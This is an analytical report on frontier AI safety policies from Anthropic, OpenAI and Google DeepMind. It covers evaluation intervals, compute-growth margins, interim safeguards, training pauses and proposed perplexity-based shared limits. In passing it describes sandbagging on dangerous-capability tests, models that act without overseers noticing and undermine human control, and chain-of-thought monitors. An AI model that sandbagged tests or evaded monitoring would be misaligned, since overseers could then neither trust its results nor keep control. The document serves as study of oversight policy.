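| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (May 2024) | Every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning | At least sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements | None; informal forecasts |
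| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external release, and after material gains | None; adjustable alert thresholds |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk reports every three to six months | None |

Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, so neither company's current policy has a numerical margin.

### The 2024 compliance review

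When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it also published a review of how well it had followed the policy in the first year. It found a few shortfalls and judged that they all posed minimal risk. The most recent evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company considered the delay worthwhile because its teams used the time to improve their elicitation.

Another shortfall bears more directly on the margin. In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this was acceptable for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might later need quantitative predictions.

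Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In the 2023 survey, chain of thought had a compute-equivalent gain of more than nine on many benchmarks. If it helped as much on a test for dangerous capabilities, leaving it out would outweigh a sixfold buffer. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's staff who had worked on the policy conceded that the company had significantly under-elicited the model, but argued that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have carried it across. The post's author also thought a crossing unlikely. The model's distance from the thresholds made up for a large measurement error, but models close to a threshold will not have that margin.

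The same discussion included a clearer example of a missing margin. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomous replication was a 50% success rate on a certain kind of task, and the company later used five such tasks as its early warning. A commenter pointed out that a model above this threshold could easily pass only two of the five. A model exactly at 50% has a one-half chance of passing two or fewer. The commenter acknowledged that the scoring may have made the test somewhat more conservative, because it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

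### Thoroughness against speed

Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six to avoid what it called "rushed elicitation". It had found that the three-month schedule forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The new rule also set when the evaluation must start. The old deadline applied to the end, which was awkward, as another commenter under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* observed, because a team that does not know how long its tests will take cannot tell when it has to begin.

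The three-day delay used much less of the margin than the remedy, which added three months between checks. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grows 35-fold a year, which is about 3% in three days. At the company's informal rate for post-training, threefold a year, post-training contributes a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Pretraining could contribute up to another factor of four before it required a new assessment. Together they could produce up to 5.3-fold growth under the old three-month schedule and 6.9-fold under the new six-month one. Growth under the new schedule could therefore have exceeded the old sixfold buffer before any assessment began, but Anthropic abandoned that buffer in the same revision.

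Even six months was not a firm limit, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due without specifying how often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives the example of a developer that checks after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, and so begins the full assessment six weeks late. Commenters thought Anthropic clearly intended to stay within six months. The author agreed but still wanted a promise that outsiders could hold the company to.

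A longer assessment is often worthwhile because, although it raises a in the formula, it can lower e by giving testers more time for elicitation and for finding faulty tests. Another week is worth adding if it reduces the possible error by more than capability grows in that week, which is about 4% at 9-fold growth a year and about 9% at 81-fold. If testers discover during that week that they forgot chain-of-thought prompting, the reduction in error is many times larger than the growth at either rate. A fifth round of prompt adjustments may not reduce the error enough to justify another week, and the faster capability grows, the sooner further testing stops being worthwhile.

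A longer assessment also describes an older model. If testers spend a month examining a checkpoint, the newest version will have 1.2 times the checkpoint's effective compute when they finish if effective compute grows 9-fold a year, and 1.4 times if it grows 81-fold. Anthropic accepted a similar delay in July 2026, when it allowed its risk reports to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. It wanted the reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each new model, and expected this to be easier if staff did not have to add very recent changes at short notice.

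One alternative is to test the final model before each release, so that less growth separates the test from the decision. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called a six-month interval acceptable in 2024 but expected testing before release to become preferable once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. It also noted that such testing is costly and delays the product, which gives a company a reason to hurry the tests. Hurrying makes the measurement error grow again when the margin is smallest.

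### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes a known, steady growth rate. The yearly rates above describe a series of models, and a single model in training can grow much faster. In the 100-day pretraining run from the previous section, a model that crosses the trigger level on day 5 has used six times as much compute by day 30. At 9-fold growth a year, the same rise would take almost ten months. If the model crosses the trigger level on day 17 or later, its compute will rise less than sixfold before the run ends, so a sixfold margin covers the rest of pretraining however long the assessment takes. A developer should therefore calculate the growth for the run it is conducting and add post-training separately.

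Jumps in ability are harder to allow for. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that a model's ability can jump between two checkpoints, and the size of such a jump does not depend on how quickly people work. Shorter assessments reduce g × (c + a + s), but the margin must still be at least as large as the jump. The developer would have to add a term for the largest jump it considers plausible, and there is little data for estimating it. In 2024, Anthropic relied on improvement being smooth, which amounted to setting that term to zero.

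Effective compute may also fail to track the dangerous ability. In 2023 Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by, for example, the model's loss on a test set, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A model can learn to use hacking tools without predicting ordinary text any better. Under its later policy, Anthropic measured performance on subjects closer to the dangers, such as coding and science, but it still had no such scale for post-training.

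The 35-fold estimate shows how much this omission matters. Without its post-training factor, growth is about 12-fold a year, or 3.4-fold in six months, and a sixfold margin looks comfortable. With the factor, six months of growth is 5.9-fold, which uses up nearly all of the margin. However, the factor is the least certain part of the estimate, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggests that it is too high. Post-training also advances some skills faster than others, so a single margin may be generous for biology and too small for cybersecurity.

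Finally, growth can accelerate during the interval. A developer usually estimates the growth rate, g, from past data, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that by the time a year of very fast growth shows up in the data, the current pace is even faster. Suppose the pace rises steadily over a year from 9-fold to 81-fold annual growth. At the end of the year, the developer measures 27-fold growth over the past 12 months and expects 5.2-fold growth in the next six, so a sixfold margin seems sufficient. But at the current pace of 81-fold a year, capability will grow 9-fold in those six months, even if the acceleration stops that day.

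If the acceleration continues, capability grows by more than the current rate implies. The excess, measured in doublings, rises with the square of the time from one check to finished safeguards. Halving that time halves the growth at the current rate and cuts the excess by three quarters. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own research therefore gains more from a short interval than the basic formula suggests.

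## Safeguards applied before the result is confirmed

When growth uses up the safety margin, a model can cross the capability threshold while testers are still working out whether it has. If the developer waits for their answer, the model will meanwhile have only the safeguards meant for a less dangerous model. To prevent this, a policy can require the developer to treat a model as dangerous when it is unclear whether it has crossed the threshold, to prepare safeguards before they are needed, or to apply milder safeguards at a lower level of capability.

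### Treating a doubtful model as dangerous

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic presumed that a model had crossed a threshold unless the company's testers could show otherwise. If they could not, the company had to move the model from its baseline protections, the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, to the stronger ASL-3 Standard. This applied whether the testers put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold at 50% or 90%.

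ASL-3 covered deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic needed several layers of defence and had to show, by attacking its own system, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. For security, it had to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, but not from state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected the security work alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its staff.

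A model that might be past one threshold might also be past the next, and ASL-3 would then be too weak. For biological and similar weapons, the next threshold was the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme that already has its own experts. Anthropic therefore had to do a follow-up assessment against this higher threshold while it upgraded the safeguards, and it could not release the model until it had finished both.

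This rule left part of the interval uncovered because it took effect at the end of the comprehensive assessment rather than at the trigger. In the example with invented dates, the preliminary test gives a warning sign on 1 May and the executives decide on 5 June. A model already on the market could have stayed under its old safeguards for those five weeks. If the model is unreleased, the developer can prevent misuse by customers by withholding it, but someone could still steal the weights.

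### Interim measures under version 2.2

After the decision, the company still had to install the safeguards, which takes three weeks in the example. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler to put in place. The policy gave four examples:

- block the model's responses;
- have a less capable model answer in one domain, such as virology, while the stronger model handles everything else;
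- make automated monitoring more sensitive, so that it flags more conversations;
- store the weights in an isolated network that serves no other purpose.

These measures had to provide the same level of assurance as ASL-3. The full standard is still useful because quick measures tend to be blunt. Blocking every question about viruses stops vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers, whereas a carefully trained filter can tell many of their requests apart. Where several measures were safe enough, Anthropic committed to choosing those that changed the service least for its customers.

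The two officers had to share their plan with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of the board, but the policy did not require either to approve it. So the people who ran the company also judged whether a temporary safeguard was as good as the one it stood in for.

If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold until it could meet the deployment standard. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It expected to take these steps rarely. If either step turned out to be a mistake, the company could put a withdrawn model back on sale within days, but it would have to repeat the training to replace deleted weights. Deleting the weights also would not affect a copy that someone had already stolen. The policy also restricted the training of comparable models, which the next section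 covers.

Substitution has since become a standing safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. This group avoids the substitution, but everyone else with a legitimate question about computer security still gets an answer from the weaker model.

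### Preparing safeguards early

OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a capability threshold. In the example, a developer following this rule could start on 1 May and finish on 22 May, two weeks before the decision. The protections would then be in place by the decision date, 5 June, instead of 26 June, and the model would have 46 days to grow beyond the trigger level instead of 67. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would rise by a factor of about 1.7 in that time instead of 2.2.

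Preparing safeguards early takes engineering time but takes nothing away from users, so a false alarm does little harm. However, the safeguards protect no one until the developer switches them on. How much this matters depends on the model's stage of deployment. For models that reach High, the lower of its two threshold levels, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and security controls during development. A late decision on an unreleased model therefore mostly delays the product. High cybersecurity ability is an exception, because OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

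The framework also uses one threshold as a deadline for preparing for the next. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level. But version 2 did not define the safeguards for the Critical level in any of its three areas, so preparation had to begin with defining them. It required a halt to further development until OpenAI had done so.

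OpenAI considers an approach similar to Anthropic's presumption when there is doubt about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a dangerous-capability test than it would in real use. If testers cannot overcome sandbagging, they could judge the model by a cautious upper estimate of what it would have scored otherwise. OpenAI's framework lists this as a potential response in an area the company is still researching.

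### Milder duties at a lower level

Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels make some protections apply earlier, at a lower level of capability. A model that reaches a tracked level gets a risk assessment and mitigations in proportion to the harm it could do, which is less than at a critical level. These duties apply to the model immediately, unlike OpenAI's preparation. They also do not depend on doubt about whether the model has reached a critical level, as Anthropic's presumption does.

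*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets two tracked levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise its circumstances and act without its overseers noticing. Cybersecurity and harmful manipulation have critical levels but no tracked ones, so a model approaching the critical level for cyberattacks does not pass through a lower tier first.

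It is unclear whether the weapons level gives much warning. Its definition is the same as the critical level's except that it says "significant" instead of "severe", and the framework does not explain how the two differ in practice. If testers cannot tell them apart, a model could reach both levels at about the same time. GovAI's reviewer welcomed the new tier but considered this a weakness, and also called the definition of the stealth level vague. A model reaches the stealth level when the company cannot rule out that the model's abilities significantly undermine human control. This wording builds a presumption like Anthropic's into the threshold, so doubt is enough to trigger the duties, but it does not specify which tests could remove that doubt.

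Google DeepMind adjusts its response to the size of the possible harm, while version 2.2 required the full safeguards for any model that testers could not show to be below the capability threshold. Neither rule adjusts the response to the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but Claude Opus 4's knowledge in this area had improved so much that it no longer could. It did rule out the next threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

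The deployment safeguards narrowly targeted these weapons and included classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are very large files, so this limit would slow a theft and give the company more time to notice it.

Later testing did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed this protection. When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company had supported gave ambiguous results, and the company noted that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

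Anthropic eventually reached a positive finding about a later model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This resembles the 2025 threshold, though the wording has changed. The finding shows that the danger Anthropic guarded against in 2025 was realistic, but it is weak evidence about Opus 4, which was more than fifteen months older. It therefore remains unclear whether the safeguards on Opus 4 protected the public from a dangerous model or inconvenienced the users of a harmless one.

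The same system card suggests how Anthropic now handles uncertain assessments. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the next biological threshold, the ability to functionally replace the rare experts who could develop a novel weapon, and it kept its existing biological safeguards. Under version 2.2, the test would have been whether Anthropic had shown that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. This judgement might have passed or failed, depending on how uncertain it was.

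Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the corresponding decision for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but wanted to know what score would have led to a different one. The results he quotes are mixed. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made persistent errors of judgement. A company can defend either conclusion unless it decides beforehand which of these findings counts for more.

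### Anthropic's AI research threshold in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of models it did not yet have. It had updated the threshold that August, among the policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy now provides two ways to meet it. One is a model that can replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The other is the doubled rate of progress described earlier, whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

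| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's August risk report |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic files to go public and warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | In an amended filing, it adds that this has happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
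| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and judges that this model has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | In a second amended filing, it states that it has met the threshold |

The last two entries are consistent because they concern different things. The system card of 9 November assessed one model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not consider that it met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and wrote that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Outside testing supported the second point. METR (2026) had examined an early snapshot and reported on 23 September that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. The determination appeared in Anthropic's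 *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a day after the system card, and was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Expectations can justify safeguards because evidence about the pace of research arrives late. Benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. OpenAI's framework defines Critical self-improvement partly as a generational advance in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before it confirmed the crossing. OpenAI therefore added a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which could reveal the danger sooner.

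Several observers thought that Anthropic had acted late. Four days before the determination, Cotra (2026) compared METR's estimate with the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected to the judgement on Mythos 5.2 for a similar reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic took 118 days to say so. At twice the usual pace, that is equivalent to almost eight months of ordinary progress.

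METR had seen a private version of the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this version stated its conclusion less confidently than the public one. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. The 0.03 gap between that figure and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so "less than two" made the result sound safer than the evidence supported.

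There is also evidence that the threshold had not been crossed. According to Zinner, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards this view of the July models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also made its determination in a document for investors. A company that sells shares can be sued for failing to disclose a serious risk, so it has a reason to announce a probable crossing early, whatever its safety policy requires.

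Outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had METR redact its forecasts for future models. It is also unclear what changed on 10 November. The policy includes plans to record all critical AI development, to have AI systems search those records for threats from insiders and from other AI systems, and to test models for misaligned behaviour more systematically. In the filing, however, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Anthropic already had safeguards in place for Opus 4 when it announced its doubt, but in November 2026 it made the announcement first. How much time this gained depends on how soon the protections follow.

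### False alarms and delay

Whether to protect a model before confirmation depends on the cost of the safeguard, the harm it might prevent and the chance that the model has crossed. Suppose that a safeguard costs C per week, in lost sales and in useful work that it blocks, and that it prevents an expected harm of H per week if the model is past the threshold. If p is the probability of a crossing, the safeguard is worth applying during the assessment when

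p × H > C

OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as severe harm. If an unprotected model past the threshold had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage in any week, H would be $20 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million a week, such as tighter monitoring, would then be worth applying if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold were above 5%. Withdrawing the model, at $10 million a week, would be worth it if the chance were above 50%. A developer that put the chance at 10% should therefore tighten its monitoring but keep the model on the market.

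If the weekly chance of disaster were instead one in 1,000, the two figures would fall to 0.5% and 5%, and the same developer should withdraw the model. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so the calculation firmly supports only safeguards with small downsides. People who agree about the test results can still reasonably disagree about safeguards with large downsides.

The formula also does not account for whether a mistake can be undone. A developer can relax an unnecessary filter the day after testers clear the model, but it cannot recover stolen weights. This favours tightening security first, even if the chance of crossing the threshold is small. Customers also barely notice most security measures, whereas filters on the model's answers affect them immediately.

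Anthropic's recent releases give some idea of that effect. It tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, which could still mean tens of thousands of interruptions per million sessions, mostly for people who work in biology or computer security. By September the company had reduced false positives, but it kept a wider margin and still blocked some benign uses because Fable 5.1 was more capable in cybersecurity. Better filters lower C, which lowers the probability at which early protection becomes worthwhile.

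A safeguard that does not work has drawbacks but no benefit. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. It revised its estimate of the past risk upwards, though to no more than "low". A developer that relies on safeguards instead of a confirmed result has to check them as carefully as it would have checked the model.

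### The incentive to finish the assessment

Precaution may also weaken the incentive to finish the assessment. Once a company has installed the safeguards, confirming the danger changes nothing, and ruling it out only lets the company remove protections it has already paid for. The company may then see little point in an expensive laboratory study that takes months. But others, such as governments and developers of similar models, need to know whether the danger is real. Version 2.2 set no deadline for resolving the doubt. Anthropic had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, but it did not have to find out whether the model needed them.

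One argument for applying safeguards early is that waiting for confirmation creates a worse incentive. If stronger safeguards apply only after a positive result, the company can sell the model under weaker ones until then, so it has a reason to let the assessment drag on. Presuming that the model needs the stronger safeguards puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which is best able to resolve it. The safeguards' false positives annoy customers, so a company that believes its model is harmless has a commercial reason to prove it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required a follow-up assessment against the next threshold before release, so the company could not stop testing once it had applied ASL-3 safeguards.

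The more the safeguards cost, the stronger the company's commercial reason to seek a result. If they cost little, it may never seek one, but keeping them then does little harm, at least until the model approaches a level for which they are too weak. The Opus 4 case gives the objection only limited support, since Anthropic did look for more evidence after applying ASL-3. The question stayed open because the trial's results were ambiguous and stronger models arrived, and a stronger incentive would not have removed either obstacle. A deadline for the assessment could still help where a company has lost interest, provided the safeguards stay in place if the deadline passes without a result.

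## Pausing or limiting training during the assessment

Safeguards reduce the harm a model can do, but they do not stop it from becoming more capable. To limit that growth, a developer can stop training or cap how much further it may go. The developer can also let training continue and withhold the release. Depending on the policy, training stops when the warning sign appears, when the assessment confirms the result, or in response to a forecast. The later training stops, the more growth the safety margin has to cover.

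### What stops training under each policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy required training to stop earliest, as soon as a model passed the warning tests, unless stronger security was already in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the wider commitment as a pause in development and deployment whenever Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The one exception, in a footnote, was that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely.

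Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) moved the pause in training to the end of the comprehensive assessment. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it immediately, Anthropic would not train any model with "comparable or greater capabilities", meaning at least the same effective compute. Staff were to compare models in pretraining with that model and pause any that matched it. Training could resume once the security was in place and the company judged it sufficient, even if the filters for customer use were not ready, because customers do not use a model that is still in training.

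Suppose executives decide on 5 June that a model needs stronger security, which will be ready on 26 June. A successor is on day 30 of pretraining and has reached 75% of the first model's effective compute. At constant computing power, it reaches the first model's level on day 40, 15 June, and has to pause for 11 days until the security is ready. If it had reached only 50% by 5 June, it would reach that level on 5 July and would not have to pause.

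This rule had no effect during testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer could choose to cap further training for a model just below the threshold, but also only after the assessment was finished.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development at Critical capability only until it had specified the safeguards, which can take much less time than building them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also required a description of the safeguards for each threshold, but earlier, before Anthropic trained a model that reached that threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on preliminary evidence, before it had a confirmed result, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

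| Policy | What stops training | What lets it resume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | The trigger, if stronger security is not ready | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (2024) | The trigger, although the company may respond in other ways | Mitigations |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | The confirmed result, or failure to rule out a crossing, if security is not ready | ASL-3 security that the company judges sufficient |
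| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | The confirmed result, at the Critical level | A specification of the safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The confirmed result or a forecast, in stated competitive situations only | A strong argument that the risk is contained, safety that matches competitors', or loss of the lead |

### What each measure leaves running

In the 100-day pretraining run from earlier, testers begin a 30-day assessment on day 25. If nobody intervenes, the model's training compute grows 2.2-fold before they finish.

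| Measure | Growth in the model's training compute during the assessment | What can still raise capability |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | None | Scaffolding, more computation per task, better elicitation |
| Cap at a 1.5-fold rise | 1.5-fold, reached after 12.5 days | The same, and any post-training that the cap does not count |
| Release withheld | 2.2-fold | Everything except what customers and outside programmers would add |

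A full stop also means that the tested checkpoint is still the newest one when the executives meet, so further training cannot make the result out of date. But the company's researchers keep working during the stop. Anthropic estimates that algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, they improve by about 9% in a month. If the developer can use that improvement in the rest of the run, it saves about six of the remaining 75 days, so a 30-day pause delays the finished model by about 24 days.

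A cap disrupts training less than a pause because training stops only if the allowance runs out before the assessment ends. But a cap measured in pretraining compute can miss gains from post-training. Suppose a model is a factor of 1.5 below the threshold and the officer limits further training to a 1.4-fold rise in effective compute, measured in pretraining. At Anthropic's informal rate for post-training, six months of improvements add another factor of 1.7, bringing the total increase to a factor of 2.4, well past the threshold. A cap on raw computation would not solve this, since fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run.

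Withholding the release works well when the danger comes from customers, but badly when it comes from automated AI research, because the company building the model would itself use it for that. Withholding the release also leaves the weights open to theft, and they become more valuable to a thief as training continues.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the language that had implied a pause. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that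 paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had two further reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too, but its own test results were so ambiguous that they made what its announcement called "a weak external case" for action. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security requirements by itself. The research organisation RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", so a pause until such security exists would have no foreseeable end.

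Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to a very costly pause. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, and no automatic pause followed. The announcement supports their argument only weakly, because the company also had investors to inform.

Critics of the change say the old promise was useful even if Anthropic never had to keep it. Breaking it in public would have damaged the company's reputation, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that the danger was real. A report that concludes the risk is too high and then defends the release will not have the same effect. Some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe the promise was binding. Other companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken theirs without adding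 the new reports and published safety goals that came with version 3.0.

Williams and Freund share some of these worries but came to accept the change. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The exception had also grown. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. They think the company could pause and fall behind, use the exception and be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk, or drop the promise openly, which they prefer. They also think Anthropic could have kept more commitments that do not depend on others, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level.

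The collective action argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a short one. At 35-fold growth a year, a competitor that keeps training gains a factor of about 1.3 in effective compute during a one-month assessment, and about 1.1 during the 11-day wait in the example. Falling that far behind would not end a company's ability to do safety research, though waiting for security that nobody knows how to build might. Anthropic could have kept the short pauses and given up the open-ended one. The best reply is that short pauses add up, since a company that stops for a month at each of four assessments in a year loses a third of that year.

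### When Anthropic still commits to delay

Version 3.4 describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and deployment as far as necessary. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then pause until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make strong arguments for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise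 a delay.

These conditions do not cover the case that worries people most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic may still pause in that case, as a revision in April 2026 made explicit. The current text states an intention, that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even when no commitment applies. Outsiders cannot tell in advance what would lead to a pause.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it expected to build, which arguably satisfied the part of the first condition about its own capabilities. Whether it must delay then depends on what it knows about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to decide. OpenAI's rapid recent progress in pretraining makes "clear evidence" of a lasting lead hard to find. If the argument that others pose similar risks anyway plays a major role in a decision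 to proceed, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

### Safety documents as a condition for training

OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 instead call for safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A rule of this kind applies even when a capability test misses the danger. It also covers reinforcement learning, which a cap on pretraining leaves out. Its strength depends on whether someone can read the documents and refuse permission, because the run will continue on schedule if a team only has to file them.

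### Shared limits based on perplexity

If the trouble with a pause is that competitors keep going, one solution is for all of them to stop at the same point. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common yardstick for this. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

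L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower is better. Perplexity is e to the power L, so a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). No developer would cross a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written chain of thought, which he expects to become less reliable.

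A limit based on pretraining loss would avoid much of the delay in a two-stage assessment. A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining, so it need not wait for the next scheduled test, and the limit applies without a confirmatory assessment. It also covers dangers that nobody has written a test for. However, it would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

Developers also need to adjust a limit of this kind to the pace of progress. OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity in these results fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would take about 11 months to go from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which is little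 longer than the assessment in the example. The new rate is based on only some of the 13 models, so it could change as more data arrives.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader appeal for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This goes further than the capability thresholds in existing policies, which allow any level of ability once the safeguards are good enough. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work before each increase in capability, and the size of each increase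 would also be limited.

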